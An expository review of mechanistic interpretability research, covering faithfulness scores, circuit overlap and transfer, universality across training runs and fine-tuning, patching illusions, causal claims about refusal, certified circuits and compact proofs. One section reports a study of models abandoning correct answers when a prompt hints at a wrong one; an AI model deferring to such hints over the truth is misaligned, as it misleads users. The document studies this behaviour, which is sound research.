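Individual prompts can have extreme faithfulness scores for a reason that has little to do with the circuit. In Wu and colleagues' results, one sentence's faithfulness was off by about 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and by around 80 with a larger one. This happens because the formula divides by how much the full model's output changes when the prompt is corrupted. If that change is close to zero, a tiny error becomes a huge one.

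Suppose the full model's preference changes by 1 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another, while the circuit's preference changes by 0.9 and 0.05. Dividing the circuit's change by the model's on each prompt gives faithfulness scores of 0.9 and 5, which average 2.95. Adding up the changes before dividing gives 0.95 / 1.01 = 0.94. Wu and colleagues recommend adding first, because prompts on which the model's preference barely changes then have little effect on the score.

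Rai and colleagues had the same problem when they tried boxes with colours instead of letters in Qwen. The score's denominator was so small that chance alone could move the score by about 122 percentage points, and they left that comparison out of the 136.

### Overlap and transfer

These studies seem to disagree about whether a circuit is specific to its prompts, but they changed different things and compared the circuits in different ways:

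| Study | What changed | Overlap of connections | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Length, form or wording of the task | Median of 0.45 to 0.55 | Both ways in 43 of 136 pairs |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, copying | Frequency of the words | Average of 0.37 to 0.76 | Mostly good, but uneven |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, two rules | The mechanism itself | Average of 0.21 | Almost none |
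| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Almost 0 between two groups | Failed one way in the published pair |

Rai and colleagues' circuits for repeated sequences also transferred in every case, which agrees with the other evidence on copying. The model can apply one copying procedure to any words, so it has little need for a separate mechanism for rare words. Changing the number of people in a sentence or the position of an item in a list can require extra computation, so a real difference in mechanism is more likely in those cases.

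Overlap alone can't show whether the differences between two circuits affect their answers. Suppose two attention heads both carry the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and either one is enough. One search keeps the first head and another keeps the second. The resulting circuits may have no connections in common, yet both give the right answer on every prompt. Now suppose two circuits of 100 connections share 99, and the first circuit's remaining connection is the only route by which "Mary" can reach the output. Their overlap is 99/101, or 0.98, but only the first circuit works.

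In Rai and colleagues' results, the overlap between circuits was a weak guide to whether they transferred. Pairs that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, and pairs that transferred one way had 0.55. Even circuits found on two halves of the same set of prompts had an overlap of only 0.58. Only the seven pairs with no transfer had a noticeably lower median, 0.45, which is still far above the 0.03 expected for random sets of connections.

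Overlap is also symmetric, so it can't show when transfer works in only one direction. The circuits for the senators and the teachers had an overlap of 0.13, but only one of them reversed the model's choice on the other sentence. In the study of word frequency, transfer may be uneven because larger circuits contain most of a smaller one. That can't explain the one-way transfers in Rai and colleagues' study, where every circuit kept the same share of the model's connections.

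The near-zero overlap between Wu and colleagues' groups of templates is therefore a good reason to suspect different mechanisms, but not proof of them. The wrong-direction case is better evidence because it tests what a circuit does. Testing function also lets researchers compare circuits in different models, which cannot share connections. For example, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) maps circuits from a smaller Llama model to a larger one.

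A circuit can work on two tasks without using the same mechanism for both. The circuit found on mixed addition and entity-binding prompts worked on both tasks because it included a mechanism for each. The same connection can also carry different information on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which an attention head for indirect object identification kept its general role of moving the right name to the output, but the signals inside it changed with the sentence template. A label for that role could hold on every template, but a description of the signals would need to specify the template.

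## Does an interpretation carry over to another network?

Two networks share no connections, so researchers have to decide what would make their circuits "the same" before comparing them. Olah and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. Their evidence came from simple features, such as curve detectors and detectors of a change from fine to smooth texture, which they found in four image networks of different designs. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

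According to Olah and colleagues, better evidence would have to show that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated activations don't show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. If universality were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

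Researchers still seldom check whether an interpretation of one network holds in another. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, notes that someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically doesn't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a GPT-2 Small trained from different random initial weights.

### What could correspond

Suppose head 7 in layer 5 of a model copies names. In a second training run, nothing favours head 7 over the other heads in that layer, because reordering the heads leaves the function unchanged. The number 7 therefore can't be part of what carries over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

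- Function. Both models have heads that do the same job, wherever those heads are. Induction heads, for example, occur in models of many sizes.
- Time of development. The mechanism appears at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens.
- Position. The heads are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth, such as halfway through the model.
- Relations to other parts. An induction head, for instance, relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.
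- Configuration. The mechanism occupies a similar region of weight space or has a similar geometry. Networks that learn to add on a clock face, for example, often arrange the numbers in a circle.

Trott considers only the first of these necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The others make the claim more specific, and agreement on several of them makes it more convincing.

### When heads form, and where

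Trott tested whether heads that attend to the previous token develop at the same time in training and at the same position in the network across different training runs. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine runs at each size that differed only in their random seed. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and measured what share of its attention each head paid to the preceding token.

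In all four sizes, the strongest such head emerged at around 1,000 training steps (roughly two billion tokens). A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the runs. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads became more selective. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their positions had little consistency across sizes beyond a slight tendency towards the middle layers.

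The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and climb at about the same time will correlate highly, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem, and the shared onset is more informative.

Trott acknowledges that he measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. A head could put 90% of its attention on the previous token and pass on almost nothing from it. Ablating the head would show how much it affects predictions. The experiment therefore shows that an attention pattern recurs across networks, which is weaker evidence than showing that a mechanism recurs.

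### One model over time, and larger models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) included causal tests in an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In the circuit for indirect object identification, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

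Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which made the next item in a sequence more likely (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this role late in training, just as a head six layers later took it over. But when Tigges and colleagues patched the connections between the steps, the expected types of head generally accounted for more than half of each step's effect. This result was stable through training and also held in the larger models, with small differences. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head for detecting repeated names that the others had.

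So a description of the steps stayed accurate for longer than a list of the heads that carried them out. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied simple tasks in one family of models, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Neural networks can learn different methods for the same simple task. One example is adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 if the clock has 12 hours. Researchers had found that a small transformer does such sums by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) then trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock and found that some used a different method.

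On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock, such as 6 and 7, lies on the same line, so the network only has to identify the line.

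If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

When c is correct, the shared factor is 1. The Pizza score then depends on how far apart a and b are:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
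| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Real networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 33% of sums right. With three circles it got 91% right, while a Clock network with three circles got 100%.

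The Pizza network had constant attention and the Clock network had ordinary attention. This difference affected which method each network learned, but so could small changes in the training settings or the starting weights. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of these methods at once. Someone who had carefully reverse engineered one of these networks could therefore have been wrong to assume that another worked the same way.

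McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each neuron is active only when the answer falls in a certain group of numbers, and different neurons use different groupings. Combining these groupings narrows the possibilities to one answer, much as a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. McCracken and colleagues found this structure in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

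Their result means that universality holds at a higher level of description, but whether a network uses Clock or Pizza still matters for some purposes, such as predicting which sums will fail when only one circle remains.

### Separate training runs of language models

In language models, how closely attention heads match between training runs depends on the layer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times each. For every head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so heads that match on short prompts may not match on longer ones. Training deeper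 models with a form of weight decay made their heads more consistent between runs and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

The residual stream was more consistent than the heads, by a measure that ignores rotations. The measure should ignore them because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, so one run might store "French" along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that a sparse autoencoder trained on one run of Pythia-70M reproduced another run's activations less accurately than guessing their average every time. When McCann aligned the two runs with a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second run as on the first. This suggests that much of the apparent difference came from the choice of coordinates, though good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every label still fits.

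Single neurons match less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five runs of GPT-2 Small and found that only about 6% of neurons had a close counterpart in another run. Ablating these neurons changed the predictions far more than ablating all the others. This result is surprising, since the others are far more numerous, and it deserves replication. The study also matched neurons by correlating their activations, which Olah and colleagues had warned can make two different features look the same.

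Whole circuits can also differ between networks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that the network from one training run matched brackets about as accurately as those from the other runs, but its specialised attention was in the first layer instead of the second.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights, so the parts of the fine-tuned model have known counterparts in the original. It therefore makes sense to ask whether, for example, head 7 in layer 5 still has the same function after fine-tuning.

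Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide the most direct evidence that an interpretation can carry over to another network in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied models that switch away from a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

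They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without such hints. The tuned models began to follow hints in chat format. Resetting eight heads they had found in Meta's own instruction-tuned version reversed 54% to 73% of the switches. So an interpretation from one fine-tuned model passed a causal test in other models fine-tuned from the same base model.

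The models varied more in how strongly they used these heads. Another developer's fine-tuned version of the same base model was clearly more susceptible to hints than Meta's. In two families of models, a final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of hints. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models from before and after that stage, each model's susceptibility moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

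In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found a similar combination of stable heads and changed behaviour. They gave models a false one-sentence claim, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models followed such claims 65% to 87% of the time, and their instruction-tuned versions 22% to 37%. The most important heads overlapped by 0.60 to 0.82 between the two versions, and the most important connections by 0.39 to 0.61. Pandere and colleagues expect tools built on base models to transfer directly to the tuned ones. That is plausible for interventions on whole heads, but less so for a circuit specified by its connections.

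Tools for reading features, such as autoencoders, may transfer too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a language model that generates text by filling in masked words. Autoencoders trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruction-tuned model as those trained on the instruction-tuned model itself, except at the deepest layer.

Other results suggest that an interpretation may not hold after further training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that training for reasoning brought in attention heads that were not active in the base model's circuit, so a map of the base model would have missed them. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct further on science questions. Supervised training kept 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and reinforcement learning kept 68%. The 52% is close to chance, because the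 circuit after supervised training contained 46% of all the model's heads, and a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. Some of the loss may also come from noise in the circuit search. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much.

### From one studied model to another

How much a researcher can infer depends on how the two models are related. If one is a fine-tuned version of the other, the heads found in the first are a good place to start in the second, and ablating them there is a quick test. The researcher still needs to measure their strength again and check whether new heads now play the same role. Long training can weaken even this inference, as shown by the name mover head that stopped functioning as one.

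If the second model comes from a new training run, the researcher can at most expect it to have the same function, and must search for the parts that perform it. Trott suggests that this expectation is most reasonable for mechanisms that work directly on tokens and clearly help predict the next one, such as induction heads. If the second model has a different design, or the task has several good solutions, the model may not even use the same algorithm.

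If half of all training runs develop some mechanism, a researcher who studies a single network has an even chance of finding it. Studying more runs gives stronger evidence that the mechanism is common, but the evidence grows slowly. If 72% of runs developed it, nine randomly chosen runs would all have it about 5% of the time (0.72⁹), so finding it in all nine doesn't rule out that more than a quarter of runs lack it.

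## What tests would show that an interpretation holds on new inputs?

An interpretation can agree with a network on every familiar input and still describe the wrong procedure. Suppose a network closes the most recent bracket that is still open, but a researcher concludes that it closes the most recent opening bracket, even if that bracket has already been closed. Both rules make the right predictions on "( ) [ ]". They differ only when brackets are nested. After "[ ( )", the network predicts "]", but the researcher's rule predicts ")".

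Inputs on which rival descriptions make different predictions test a description better than more inputs of the same kind. Testing the researcher's rule on a million new strings without nesting, for example, would not reveal the mistake. Scoring a description on held-out text, as researchers did for single weights, has the same limit if the new text is of the same kind as the old.

### Simplified copies of a network

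Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran such a test on small two-layer transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained the networks on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then tested the networks on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

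The trained networks seemed to follow a procedure much like one that other researchers had written by hand. The first attention layer computes the current depth, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, from the whole sequence so far. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at that depth. After "[", the depth is 1 and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is "[", so the next bracket should be "]".

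Researchers often reach this kind of interpretation by looking at a simplified version of a layer's activations. Friedman and colleagues built the simplified versions as working networks, so that they could compare them with the originals. They changed the second attention layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the layer's queries and keys varied most on 1,000 training sequences.
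- They sorted the queries and keys from those sequences into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which is called one-hot attention. This change needs no data.

The table compares the original networks with two of the simplified versions:

| Test sequences | Original network's accuracy | Four directions instead of 32 | One-hot attention |
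|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | 100% | Nearly always the same predictions | Close match |
| New arrangements | Nearly 100% | Many different predictions | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Worse match than on familiar arrangements | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Someone who had studied only the four-direction version or only the clustered version would have underestimated how well the network handles new arrangements. Someone who had studied only the version with one-hot attention would have overestimated how well it handles deep nesting. On deeply nested inputs, the original network sometimes gives the most attention to the right bracket but spreads too much over others, and one-hot attention hides this weakness.

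Simplifying a network can discard important information. Suppose, for example, that a network stores whether bracket depth is odd or even as +10 or −10 along one direction, and the exact depth, multiplied by 0.1, along another. The odd-or-even direction accounts for nearly all the variation, so a researcher who keeps only one direction will keep that one. It is enough to identify the depth if depths never exceed 2, but if they go up to 4, the simplified network confuses 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Friedman and colleagues found that simplified networks made this kind of error, attending to brackets whose depth was wrong by an even number.

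Fitting the simplification on more varied data might help, but it could still omit a rare or weakly represented feature that accounts for too little of the variation.

Larger, four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java functions showed a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages.

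However, deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. How large a change looks to a researcher may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly it tests an interpretation.

### An edit that works through an unused path

Patching tests more than agreement does, because it changes the network and measures the result. Researchers can patch a whole layer, or they can change only how far its activations extend along one direction. If a is the layer's activation vector on the current input, a′ is its activation vector on another input, and v is a direction of length 1, then

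patched activations = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the output can change as it should even if the network doesn't store the relevant information along v.

Here is a simplified version of their example. A network outputs its input x by carrying it along a path that bypasses a layer of two units. The first unit's activation is always x, but its outgoing weight is 0. The second unit has an outgoing weight of 2, but its activation is always 0. The layer therefore contributes nothing. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5:

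| What is patched | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The whole layer | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between the units | (3, 2) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal gives exactly the output that the network would produce for x = 5. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs. The edit moves half of that difference onto the normally dormant second unit, a path the network never uses on its own.

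Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that the outgoing weights ignore and patching along the rest. In the example, this leaves the second unit, and patching it has no effect.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model relies on which of two names came first. They used gradients to search for a direction that would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. One search covered the units of an MLP layer that earlier researchers had considered unimportant for the task. The other covered the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that the preference reverses:

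| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the three attention heads that copy the name.)

The direction in the residual stream passes the test, but the one in the MLP layer loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers could still find an effective direction in that layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one is very weak evidence that the layer has learned anything relevant.

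### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations usually vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, since nothing requires the directions of variation to be at right angles to the ignored ones. Even a faithful direction will then have a component that those weights ignore, so the test can reject it.

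Their counterexample also needs only two dimensions. One unit is always 0 and has an outgoing weight of 2, and the other carries x and has an outgoing weight of 1. The direction that carries the information is clearly (0, 1), and patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But (0, 1) is the sum of (−0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0.4, 0.2). Patching with (0.4, 0.2) alone gives only 1.8, so a faithful direction seems to fail.

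The 1.8 depends on leaving (0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale this vector to length 1 in order to patch along the whole line through it, which gives an output of 5. Rescaling removes the loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger.

Their broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their own example, where the bypass path is a third unit inside the layer, rotating the layer's coordinates makes the faithful and illusory directions swap roles. They reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

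Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. A large percentage reduction in preference can be a small change if the preference was slight to begin with. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share such a signal, so removing almost half of the preference by patching one component is significant.

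The two groups agree more about GPT-2 than about terminology. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and concluded that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about the names' positions, so both groups would reject the claim that the model normally stores this information there. Changing this direction does change the answer, but this result describes the edited network. The failure of the whole-layer patch is a better guide to what the unedited network will do on new sentences than the success along one direction.

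### Three claims about refusal

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim: association, intervention and counterfactual. They apply all three to a claim about why language models refuse harmful requests.

Suppose a researcher records activations in one layer and finds that they predict whether the model will refuse. This association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses those activations to refuse. For example, earlier layers might detect violent words and separately affect the recorded activations and the refusal.

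At the intervention level, the researcher changes the activations and finds that the model refuses more often. The researcher can now claim that this change affects refusal on the kinds of prompts tested, but still can't call these activations "the refusal mechanism", because other parts of the network might produce refusals too. The result also doesn't show that the change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal.

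A counterfactual claim concerns one case, for example that a model which answered a harmful request would have refused it if certain activations had been different. Averages can't establish such a claim. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts, and 60 after an intervention. The intervention may have caused 20 new refusals and reversed none, or it may have caused 50 and made the model comply with 30 prompts it had refused.

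Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims require a model of what stays fixed when the activations change, which patching does not provide. This seems too strict for the simplest case. If nothing in the run is random, rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed shows exactly what this network would have produced. Claims such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" are harder to test, because the researcher must decide which activations would have changed together. Even a correct answer would apply only to the prompt tested.

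Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often researchers overstate their evidence. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, for instance by using "encodes" for a result that showed only prediction. The figure is rough because a language model made the initial judgments and many such verbs are ambiguous.

### When should a result transfer?

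Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of transportability, which Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to work out when a causal effect found in one setting applies in another. The main task is to identify how the settings differ and determine whether those differences change the effect.

In a simple case, the settings differ only in how common certain groups of inputs are. Then

effect in the new setting = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the new setting).

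Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points on English prompts and by 5 points on French ones. In a test with 90% English and 10% French prompts, the average effect is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 points. For users who write half their prompts in English and half in French, the expected effect is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 points.

Reweighting the old results works only if the effect within each language stays the same and the researcher has tested every group that occurs in the new setting. It can't predict the effect on a new kind of jailbreak, for example, because that effect was never measured. The data must also separate the possible causes. If every harmful prompt in the test is also rude, the results can't show whether the intervention's effect depends on harm or on rudeness.

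The theory doesn't specify which differences matter inside a language model, so researchers have to propose them and test them. Joshi and colleagues leave to future work whether their framework can predict failures. But a researcher who states the assumptions can see which experiment to run next, which in this example would use polite harmful prompts and rude harmless ones.

### Certifying which parts belong to a circuit

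Researchers can try to prove that part of an interpretation will not change, instead of testing more inputs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Circuits* for the decision about which parts belong to a circuit. Their method works with any procedure that finds a circuit from a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles.

The method deletes each photograph with 60% probability, finds a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A channel belongs to the certified circuit if it reliably appears in more than 95% of the circuits. If it is reliably absent from more than 95%, the method certifies that it does not belong. The method makes no decision about other channels and leaves them out.

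The guarantee comes from a simple calculation. Changing one photograph can affect only the runs that kept it, which are 40% of the total. A channel that appeared in 95% of the runs would still appear in at least 55%, which is a majority. Changing two photographs could affect 64% of the runs, and the majority might disappear. In general, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

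where τ is the required share of runs and p is the probability of deletion. Here τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, so r = 1. With p = 0.99, r rises to 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the examples, so the method needs a much larger dataset.

Anani and colleagues prove that such edits don't change the majority decision about any certified channel. This is slightly weaker than their claim that the certified circuit is unchanged, because a channel whose share fell from 95% to 55% would keep its majority but no longer meet the threshold for certification.

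The guarantee covers changes to the examples used to find the circuit. It says nothing about the circuit's accuracy on unusual photographs, which the researchers measured separately. They kept only the circuit for one class in the image classifier ResNet-101, set all other channels to zero, and tested the result on photographs of that class:

| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
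|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. A circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100% on photographs of crocodiles. Removing channels that support other classes could push a circuit towards this behaviour, and the test would not detect it because it includes no photographs of other classes. The researchers also report each circuit's score at the size that did best on each set of photographs.

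The third row is also a poor result if the circuit is supposed to explain the full network. The full network is right on only 7% of those photographs, while the circuit is right on 94%. A faithful explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes, but someone relying on this circuit would expect the network to perform far better than it does.

The gain in accuracy also depends on the network. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed in accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Certification improves stability more reliably. When the researchers searched for circuits again on shifted photographs, certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary ones did.

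Anani and colleagues compare their approach with that of Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), who keep the circuit fixed and prove that it remains faithful under small changes to the input. That guarantee is closer to what we want from an interpretation, but it requires exact verification and has so far worked only for small models and simple image datasets.

### Proofs from the weights

One can also use a network's weights to prove something about its output on every input in a stated range. Suppose both inputs to the earlier network, which computes 3 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), lie between 0 and 1. The first unit is at most 1 and the second at most 2, so the output is at most 3 × 1 + 2 = 5. This proof is short and correct, but the true maximum is 4. Proving that requires noticing that the units can't both reach their maximum on the same input, because increasing x₂ lowers the first and raises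 the second. A better understanding of how the units interact gives a tighter bound.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea to trained networks by proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest number in a short list. They tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful interpretations led to tighter bounds. A proof is a strict test of an interpretation because it has to allow for the worst effect that anything important left out of the interpretation could have.

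One can prove a network's accuracy without an interpretation by running it on every possible input. This is practical for a network that takes four numbers, each from 0 to 63, because there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, which is too many to run. Checking every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs is no easier in a large network.

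An interpretation can shorten the proof, but small unexplained effects accumulate. Suppose an interpretation accounts for the main weights and leaves 1,000 others unexplained, each of which can change a logit by up to 0.01 in either direction. If their effects are random, they will mostly cancel and change the logit by around 0.3 or less. A proof that doesn't use information about how they combine has to allow for a change of 10, which could easily exceed the difference between the right answer and the next best. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle. The problem would be much worse in large language models, which have many small interference weights.

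### Testing a claim about quotation marks

Suppose a researcher ablates one weight in a language model and finds that the logit of the correct closing quotation mark falls on 50 Python prompts. "This weight makes the model close quotation marks" could then mean several things, and each needs its own test:

- It does so on these prompts. The ablation is nearly enough. The researcher should also ablate other weights with similar overall effects, to check that the result is specific to this one.
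- It does so on Python code of the same kind. This needs new strings drawn at random from the same source. If the effect appears on all 300 of them, the failure rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% failure rate would produce such a result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).
- It does so because a string is open. The test now needs cases that separate an open string from the things that usually accompany one, such as very long strings, strings that contain the other type of quotation mark, and unmatched marks in comments. The researcher should write down the predictions first, including where the weight should have no effect.
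- It does so in English prose. The researcher has to repeat the ablation on dialogue, with apostrophes as a likely source of error. Decoding from the activations whether a quotation is open would not be enough, because the model might not use that information.
- It is the main way in which the model closes quotation marks. The researcher must look for other routes that still work without the weight, and check that the proposed mechanism makes the same mistakes as the full model.
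- It never fails on Python strings of up to 100 tokens. No sample can establish this. It needs a proof that the rest of the network can't cancel the weight's effect on any such string, and for a model of useful size nobody has a practical way to produce one.
- Other models have a weight that does the same. The researcher has to find a candidate in each of several separately trained models and ablate it there. If the candidate has no effect in one of them, that model may close quotation marks in another way, or may spread the same job over many weights.
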